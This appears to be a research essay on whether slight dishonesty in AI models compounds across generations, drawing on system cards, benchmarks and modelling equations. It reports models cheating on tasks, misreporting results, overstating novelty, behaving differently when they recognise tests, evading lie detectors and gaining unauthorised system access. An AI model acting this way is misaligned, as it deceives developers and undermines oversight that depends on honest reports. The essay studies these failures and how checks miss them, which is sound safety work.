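OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5 with an earlier reasoning model, o3, on conversations typical of ChatGPT use. A monitor flagged deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's, a gain (the newer model's rate divided by the older one's) of 0.44. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, o3 still answered confidently in about 87% of cases and GPT-5 in 9%. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 specifically to avoid this fault, by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't do them. The improvement shows that such training can outweigh whatever GPT-5 inherited, which could still have been a tendency towards dishonesty.

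Outside testing of two recent Claude models also found an improvement, but its size depended on the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) counted how often the models took a shortcut in a task designed to tempt them to cheat. One version of the prompt added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Prompt | Fable 5.1 cheated | Fable 5.2 cheated | Gain |
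|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 57% | 34% | 0.60 |
| With the extra line | 53% | 7% | 0.13 |

On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. In some solutions, Fable 5.2 also misreported the numbers in its code, in ways that changed what the solution did. The automatic grader flagged these solutions, but they looked honest from the model's description, so peralice at first suspected a fault in the grader. From a few days of testing, peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5, even though it cheats less often.

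Independent benchmarks allow comparisons across more developers. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on the same logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists who can contact whom and asks whether one person can reach another through the rest. In some puzzles a link is missing, so the answer is no. The researchers then asked a shorter question about the part of the chain with the missing link. If a model got the long question wrong and the short one right, they counted the contradiction as deceptive behaviour. They also asked each question in reverse ("cannot contact") and combined the deception rates for the two versions in a geometric mean, so that a preference for "yes" or "no" cancels out.

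Averaged over puzzles with up to 80 people, deceptive behaviour rose from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and fell from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Wu and colleagues call the effect of updates inconsistent. For puzzles with ten people, they give exact scores for three OpenAI updates:

| Update | Earlier model | Later model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | 28.0% | 26.9% | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1 mini | 47.0% | 61.7% | 1.31 |
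| o3-mini to o4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

At this length GPT-4.1 is slightly better than GPT-4o, although it is worse overall. The zeros in the last row are also misleading, because a geometric mean is zero whenever one of its two rates is zero. On the reversed questions, o3-mini contradicted itself 10.4% of the time and o4-mini 0.1%.

The scores are weak evidence about lying, because a model can lose track of a long chain and still follow a short one. The researchers also compare accuracy on complete and broken chains, and treat consistently higher accuracy on one kind as a sign of a hidden aim. But a model that loses track and then assumes the chain is complete would score high on both measures without any such aim. Ability probably also partly explains why larger models tended to contradict themselves less in these puzzles, whereas models trained with more computing power were less honest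 in the MASK tests.

Recent models are still often dishonest in some situations. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, software requests that nobody could fulfil, such as proving from a few tests that a program has no defects. Without any added reward or pressure, the models recognised the problem but still presented the goal as achievable in about half of their answers. The researchers counted failures to notice the problem separately. They tested only one model from each developer, so the results don't show whether dishonesty rises or falls across successive releases.

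### How earlier models help to build later ones

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used Llama 2 to judge whether web documents met its quality requirements, then trained smaller classifiers on those judgments to help filter Llama 3's pretraining data. The later stages of training ran in six rounds. The best model from the previous round typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and a scoring model trained on human preferences chose the best one. Repeating this selection can compound any slight bias in the scoring model.

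Anthropic's recent accounts are mostly about research and engineering. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they are merged. Claude models also supply some of the evidence about Claude's progress. One judged whether coding sessions had succeeded, and another judged whether a Claude model or a human researcher had suggested the better next step in a project.

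By August, Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* (2026). "Leading" means that it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 development tasks from its internal records and had Claude study how staff and models carried them out. A separate Claude model then rated the degree of automation, so the 26% figure depends partly on Claude models' assessment of Claude's own work.

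These figures suggest that a model's dishonesty could affect its successor without passing through training text, though they don't measure how much training text Claude writes. A model that runs experiments for its developer influences which training methods the developer adopts. If it tests a method for reducing dishonesty and reports a doubtful improvement as clear, the developer may rely on a method that doesn't work. The successor could then stay dishonest even if no misleading report enters its training data.

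Anthropic acknowledges a broader version of this risk, writing that today's rare misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors". It also raises the possibility that well-aligned models will find solutions that people have missed. The company offers no measurement that favours either outcome, and says it has no good intuitions about a world in which models build their successors themselves. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) notes that OpenAI has also published concerns about models improving themselves.

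The pace of releases affects how soon a small gain would matter. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). At that rate, a developer would release about five models a year. If each counted as a generation, a gain of 1.1 would raise the dishonesty rate by about 60% in a year. AI assistance may shorten the intervals between releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI research at Anthropic is moving about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would.

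### Research reports that overstate their results

An experiment by the research group Epoch AI shows that current models write overstated research reports. The group gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new way of training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their methods with SDPO, a recent method designed by people that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, and Sol's achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after the researchers allowed for its slower training.

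The models' own reports gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives even a useless method more chances of a lucky score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above a typical run. The transcripts show both models recognised that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but in its report it mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures. Sol left them out of its report.

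This fits the definition of a dishonest bias more closely than most evidence from experimental chains does, because the models' own notes contradict the impression their reports give. Owen and Bye can't tell whether the models cheated on purpose, were confused or behaved incoherently.

Both reports also exaggerated how new the methods were. Some of this could be honest error. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted by Mowshowitz, Mythos 5.2, "like previous models", overestimates the novelty of minor variations on existing work. But that passage concerns a biology exercise, and it doesn't explain why Fable 5 and Sol barely acknowledged earlier methods that their own reasoning showed they were using.

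Two newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, wrote similar reports. GPT-6 Astra built its method on a partial reconstruction of SDPO without mentioning SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 presented as its main novelty a change that contributed little to its score. The tendency appeared in consecutive models from two developers, but one task and a handful of runs are far too little data to estimate how much it grows or fades from one model to the next.

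The reports would be difficult to filter out of training data. Owen and Bye found that the claims of novelty weren't directly untrue but misled by leaving things out. A grader would probably have to compare the report with the full record of training runs to notice what was missing.

### A loop that runs through users

Models can also influence their successors through the people who use them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn people's beliefs from data, strengthen those beliefs in conversation, and then learn them again from what people write. They argue that this could, over time, reduce the variety of opinion and entrench false beliefs. The loop can occur even if no developer trains on a model's outputs, and it can connect models from different companies because they all learn from the same public writing.

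The researchers support the hypothesis with a formal model, simulations with language models, and records of real conversations with GPT models. Diversity in the real conversations fell suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. That is consistent with the loop but doesn't establish it, because a new version can also attract different users or encourage different uses. Lower diversity also doesn't mean more falsehood.

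The loop could also lead a later model to learn a false health claim as fact, if a sycophantic model endorses the claim and a user then repeats it online. The later model would be making an honest mistake when it repeated the claim. It would have to acquire the tendency to mislead in another way, such as from users' approval of agreeable answers.

### Why the record cannot isolate inheritance

A successor's honesty depends on much more than what it learned from earlier models. Developers change the human-written data, the training methods and the safety training at the same time. Very roughly,

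observed gain = gain from inheritance × effect of all other changes.

The gain of 0.44 from o3 to GPT-5 could combine an inherited gain of 1.2 with other changes that cut dishonesty by 63%, or an inherited gain of 0.8 with other changes that cut it by 45%. The published figures fit both, so they don't show whether inheritance amplified dishonesty, as in the first case, or reduced it, as in the second. A rise in dishonesty from one model to the next is just as ambiguous. Wu and colleagues attribute the mixed effects of updates to differences in how companies train their models, which are not fully public.

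Models that recognise tests add another difficulty. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares figures from Anthropic's audits, in which an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity. A judge model then scores whether the tested model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. This happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

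An increase of this size could make a model appear more honest than its predecessor. Suppose a model misleads in 2% of its answers in ordinary use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 35% of tests, its measured rate is 1.30%. If its successor behaves identically but recognises 43%, the measured rate is 1.14%, or 0.88 times the earlier rate. The real effect could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction, because cheema found little in Anthropic's system card on how awareness of a test changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

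Developers' overall risk ratings don't show whether slight dishonesty grows or fades from one model to the next. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to a measured change in how often its models mislead.

A developer could measure how earlier models affect a successor's honesty by training two versions of the successor. One would be trained on the usual mix of human and model-written material. For the other, human work would replace everything that earlier models wrote, scored or selected. If both versions had the same starting weights, amount of data and safety training, any difference in dishonesty on the same questions would be due to the earlier models' contributions or to chance. A full-scale test would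 be expensive, but smaller versions of commercial models would be enough for a first estimate. No developer appears to have published such a comparison.

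## When checks between generations outpace copying

Developers usually check a model's outputs before they train a successor on them, and test the successor before they release it. Whether a slight dishonest bias grows therefore depends on how much of it copying passes on and how much these checks remove. Each training run can also introduce new dishonesty.

### Copying, correction and new dishonesty

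Let d(n) be the dishonesty rate of generation n. A simple model of one round is

d(n + 1) = g(1 − c) d(n) + s.

Here g is the gain from copying alone, c is the share of dishonesty that checks remove before the next model learns from the material, and s is the new dishonesty that each training run adds. For example, a reward for impressive-looking results could add dishonesty no matter who wrote the training text.

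Suppose g is 1.1, c is 30% and s is 0.5 percentage points. Each generation keeps 77% of its predecessor's rate and adds half a point. The rate settles where the losses equal the additions, at

s / (1 − g(1 − c)) = 0.5% / 0.23 ≈ 2.2%,

whether the first model misled in 1% of its answers or 10%. If checks remove only 5% of the dishonesty, each generation keeps 104.5% of its predecessor's rate, and the rate keeps growing. Starting from 1%, it reaches 7.7% after ten generations and 18% after twenty.

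Dishonesty fades when the fraction the checks remove, c, is greater than 1 − 1/g, where g is the factor by which dishonesty would grow each generation without them. If g is 1.1, the checks must remove more than 9% of the dishonesty. If g is 1.4, about the factor by which 1% wrong medical advice in the training data raised Qwen2.5-7B's dishonesty under pressure, they must remove more than 29%. If a grader keeps overstated reports three times as often as honest ones, they must remove more than two thirds.

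A bias can also persist without being inherited. If g is zero, every generation misleads at rate s, because each training run creates the habit again. This could explain the overstated research reports that Epoch AI found in consecutive models from two developers. In that case, changing what the training rewards would help, but stricter checks on the training text would not. Even in the chain that settles at 2.2%, halving s lowers the final rate to 1.1%, about the same reduction as raising c from 30% to 50%.

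A steady rate of dishonesty is therefore poor evidence of how much dishonesty models inherit. In the settled chain, each model is as dishonest as the one before, so the observed gain is 1, yet about 1.7 of the 2.2 percentage points came through copying. A developer could find s by measuring dishonesty in a version of the successor trained without any contribution from earlier models.

The Bayesian formula for fresh-start chains has the same form, with the learner's prior in place of s. Both formulas assume their quantities are constant, which is least plausible for c because developers increasingly use models to do the checking.

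### How a mostly honest model could help to correct itself

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that small faults in an AI system could correct themselves if the system were corrigible, meaning that it helps people find and fix its mistakes. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, a later discussion of the idea, quotes the central passage. He reasoned that an agent will generally prefer to build successors that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, the distortion will persist or get worse. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows them only roughly, it can tell that the overseer would want the next version to be more accurate.

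Many slightly faulty starting points would then lead to the same good outcome. Christiano called this a basin of attraction, like a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the rim. In his account, the protection holds only until the drift is large enough to disrupt corrigibility itself.

Christiano was writing about what an AI system wants, and a dishonesty rate is a cruder thing. A version of the argument for slight dishonesty needs five premises:

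1. The model can recognise its own misleading answers.
2. It reports them truthfully when asked.
3. The developer can turn such reports into repairs.
4. The repairs remove more dishonesty than copying and new training add.
5. A more honest successor gives better reports, so each repair makes the next one easier.

There is some evidence that models can recognise their own misleading answers, from the agents in the bidding game and from the notes Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made in Epoch AI's experiment.

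It is more doubtful that models report such faults truthfully, because Fable 5's and Sol's reports gave a better impression than their notes did. A model's overall honesty may be a poor guide to its honesty on this subject. If training has rewarded a model for appearing to succeed, it is most likely to mislead when asked about its own failures.

A model might truthfully report that it overstates weak results, and the developer might still not know which change in training would stop it. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract way of talking about engineers who test a design, understand its problems and then devise fixes. Corrigibility is necessary for this work because a system without it generally has incentives to interfere, but on this view the model doesn't improve by itself.

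The last premise, that a more honest model makes a better checker, distinguishes a basin from an ordinary filter. It also implies that a less honest model makes a worse checker. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These were invented high-stakes scenarios, so they show that a model used as a checker can distort its labels, but not how often that happens in ordinary work.

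### A threshold between shrinking and growing

To put the argument into the formula, let c fall as the dishonesty rate rises:

c = 0.4(1 − d/0.2).

Checks then remove 40% of the dishonesty when the model that helps with them is fully honest, 20% when it misleads in a tenth of its answers, and nothing when it misleads in a fifth or more. If copying multiplies dishonesty by 1.2 and no new dishonesty is added, the checks must remove one sixth of it to keep the rate steady. They do so when the model misleads in about 11.7% of its answers. Dishonesty shrinks from any lower starting rate and grows from any higher one.

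| Generation | Start at 5% | Start at 11% | Start at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 9.6% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 6.5% | 16.8% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 38.2% |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody appears to have measured how fast checks weaken as models become less honest, and the true threshold, if there is one, could be much higher or lower. Near a threshold, a single generation would reveal little about whether dishonesty will grow or fade. In the table, the chain that starts at 11% falls to 10.8% after one round, and the one that starts at 12% rises to 12.1%.

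The quality of a model's help depends on how often it misleads about its own faults. A model that misleads in 1% of its answers overall looks very safe here, but it could still mislead in more than 11.7% of its answers about its own faults.

The safe range shrinks if training introduces new dishonesty. If each training run adds 0.5 percentage points, the threshold falls from 11.7% to 9.5%, and chains that start below it level off at 2.2% instead of approaching zero. If each run adds more than about 0.82 points, the safe range vanishes. Even if the first model is perfectly honest, its successors then become more dishonest, slowly at first, until the checks stop working. The basin argument therefore requires training to add little new dishonesty, which none of its five premises guarantees.

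### What checks leave behind

The main objection is that checks remove the dishonesty they detect, so what remains is harder to detect. This happens even if every falsehood is accidental.

Suppose a first model misleads in 1% of its answers. Nine tenths of these answers contain an easy-to-spot falsehood, such as a wrong figure, and the check removes 60% of them. The other tenth mislead through emphasis or omission, and the check removes 5% of them. With a gain of 1.1 and no new dishonesty, the easy-to-spot kind shrinks to 44% of its previous level in each generation, while the subtle kind grows by 4.5%.

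| Generation | Easy to spot | Hard to spot | Total | Caught by the check | Share of dishonesty caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90% | 0.10% | 1.00% | 0.545% | 55% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 0.11% | 0.19% | 0.052% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.00% | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.008% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.00% | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.012% | 5% |

A developer who judged progress by what the check caught would see dishonesty fall to about one seventieth of its starting level in ten generations. The true rate falls only to about one sixth, and it is rising again by the tenth generation. The same check by then removes 5% of the dishonesty instead of 55%.

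The checks still help a lot in this example. The total doesn't return to 1% until about generation 52, or roughly ten years at five models a year. The main harm is that the check's record misleads the developer by becoming more reassuring as the check becomes less useful.

The problem can be worse when developers also use the check to decide what to reward. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained Llama models on situations where a truthful answer was unwelcome. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant about recent problems, and the assistant's records mention that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. A lie detector based on a model's internal activity helped label about 65,000 pairs of answers, one truthful and one deceptive. The labels gave a truthful answer 1 point, a lie the detector missed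 2 points, and a lie it caught −1.

A detector doesn't miss lies at random, and training can move a model towards the lies that score highest. If the misses were random, a lie would average 2 − 3p points, where p is the share caught, so honesty would score higher once the detector caught more than a third of lies. When the model learned by trying out its own answers, some versions ended up deceptive in more than 85% of cases while evading the detector. This training produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies or if a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization on the ready-made pairs kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

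The experiment assumed that ordinary raters preferred lies they hadn't noticed, which created a strong incentive for deception. It also covered only one round of training. Still, it shows that c depends partly on how the developer uses a check in training, because the same kind of detector can make a model more honest or just make its dishonesty harder to see.

There are several replies to the objection:

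- *Internal measurements.* A misleading answer that reads well may still leave signs in the model's internal activity, as the liking for owls did in models that no longer mentioned owls. But Cundy and Gleave's detector also read internal activity, and the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested did little better than chance on models trained to lie. Such measurements are more trustworthy if developers keep some of them for testing only and never use them to choose training data.
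- *Independent judges.* A judge with different blind spots needs to catch surprisingly little. In the example, the hard kind of dishonesty would stop growing if a second check removed just over 4% of what the first one missed. This works only if the judges really differ, and models trained on similar data may overlook the same things.
- *Fresh human data.* If human writing made up a tenth of each training set and contained none of the hard kind, that kind would shrink by about 6% per generation. Real human writing contains plenty of slanted emphasis, however, so the rate would settle above zero.
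- *Restarting from an earlier model.* This discards the changes that have built up in the weights since then, but not the faults of the earlier model or of the new training data.

These replies weaken the objection but don't fully answer it. All except the restart depend on information that the dishonesty hasn't already affected, and outsiders can't easily judge how much of that information a developer has.

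### How good current checks are

No developer appears to have published a figure for c. The nearest evidence concerns checks for much more serious faults than an overstated report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and present across their behaviour. METR reviewed that part of the report.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree, as their best guess, with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm is low. They base this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the effectiveness of safeguards or alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.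 Nonpublic examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review is still a reason to doubt that c is high. Checks that might miss a serious danger could easily miss a model that rounds up one result in a hundred. A model's limited ability also offers little protection against slight dishonesty, because overstating a result takes no special skill.

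In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models as evidence that the newer ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. This is reasonable if its checks on the earlier models were sensitive, but anything those checks missed weakens the case for every successor. Anthropic also relies on its assessment of the new models themselves, though it lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR (2026) raised this concern in March in its review of an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6.

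Another of Anthropic's investigations shows that a check can fail because it misses some of the data. In July 2026 the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and it found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Staff discovered the gap while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

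People missed the fourth case because nobody had looked in the right place, and they found it while preparing for an outside review. That supports the reply about independent judges. The wider search is reassuring about intrusions because they leave traces that a program can look for, such as web addresses, but a misleading emphasis in a report leaves no comparable trace.

It is also hard to tell whether good test results come from honest models or from models that have learned what the tests reward. Cotra (2026) makes this point about companies' published alignment benchmarks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, and notes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. The same doubt applies to any honesty test that resembles a developer's training tasks.

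### Comparing each model with the first

Checks can also fail because they compare each model only with its immediate predecessor. Suppose the dishonesty rate starts at 1% and grows by 4.5% per generation, so that the second model's rate is 1.045%. A rule that rejected any model whose rate was more than 10% higher than its predecessor's would approve every generation, although the rate would be 2.4 times its starting value after 20 generations. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the first increase would take about 780,000 answers from each model, while detecting the difference between the first model and its twentieth successor would take about 1,300 from each.

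*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a framework for AI systems that improve their own work. It measures drift from the first model in every cycle, so that small changes add up in the measurement instead of being missed between cycles. The drift score combines changes in the meaning, vocabulary, layout and variability of answers. The process stops if the score passes a set threshold, an answer breaks all of its constraints, or quality seems likely to fall back.

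The framework was tested on Qwen3-8B with 189 tasks, for up to 20 cycles each. In each cycle, the model answered, then the framework scored the answer and wrote a prompt asking for improvements.

| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift (limit 0.44) | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
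| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Truthfulness improved the least and drifted the most. Of the 170 broken constraints, 91 involved made-up claims and 48 involved overconfidence. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that models may make up more as their writing becomes more fluent. Programs can also check code and arithmetic more easily than truthfulness, so c is probably lower for honesty than for most other things developers check.

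The results provide less evidence about how well the safeguards work. The study included no run without them for comparison, and it only assumes that an unmonitored model would have drifted further. It also gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and about 91% in others. Because the model's weights never changed, each cycle was closer to revising a draft than to training a successor.

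The drift score would be a poor measure of slight dishonesty in any case. It measures how much answers differ from the first model's, so a thorough correction counts as drift, while changing "unclear" to "clear" in one report out of a hundred would barely change the score. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that comparison with the first model cannot reveal faults that model already had. If the first model misled in 1% of its answers, a successor that did the same would show no drift.

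Their theoretical analysis gives an equation of the same form as the one for copying, correction and new dishonesty. Expected drift levels off if each cycle carries over only part of the previous drift. Otherwise, it grows without limit unless something outside the loop corrects it. They present the equation as an approximation and did not fit it to their data. To forecast with either equation, a developer would need to measure its parts separately, for example by mixing known misleading reports into a batch and counting how many the checks remove. This count would probably overstate c, because it would include only misleading reports that people had been able to recognise.
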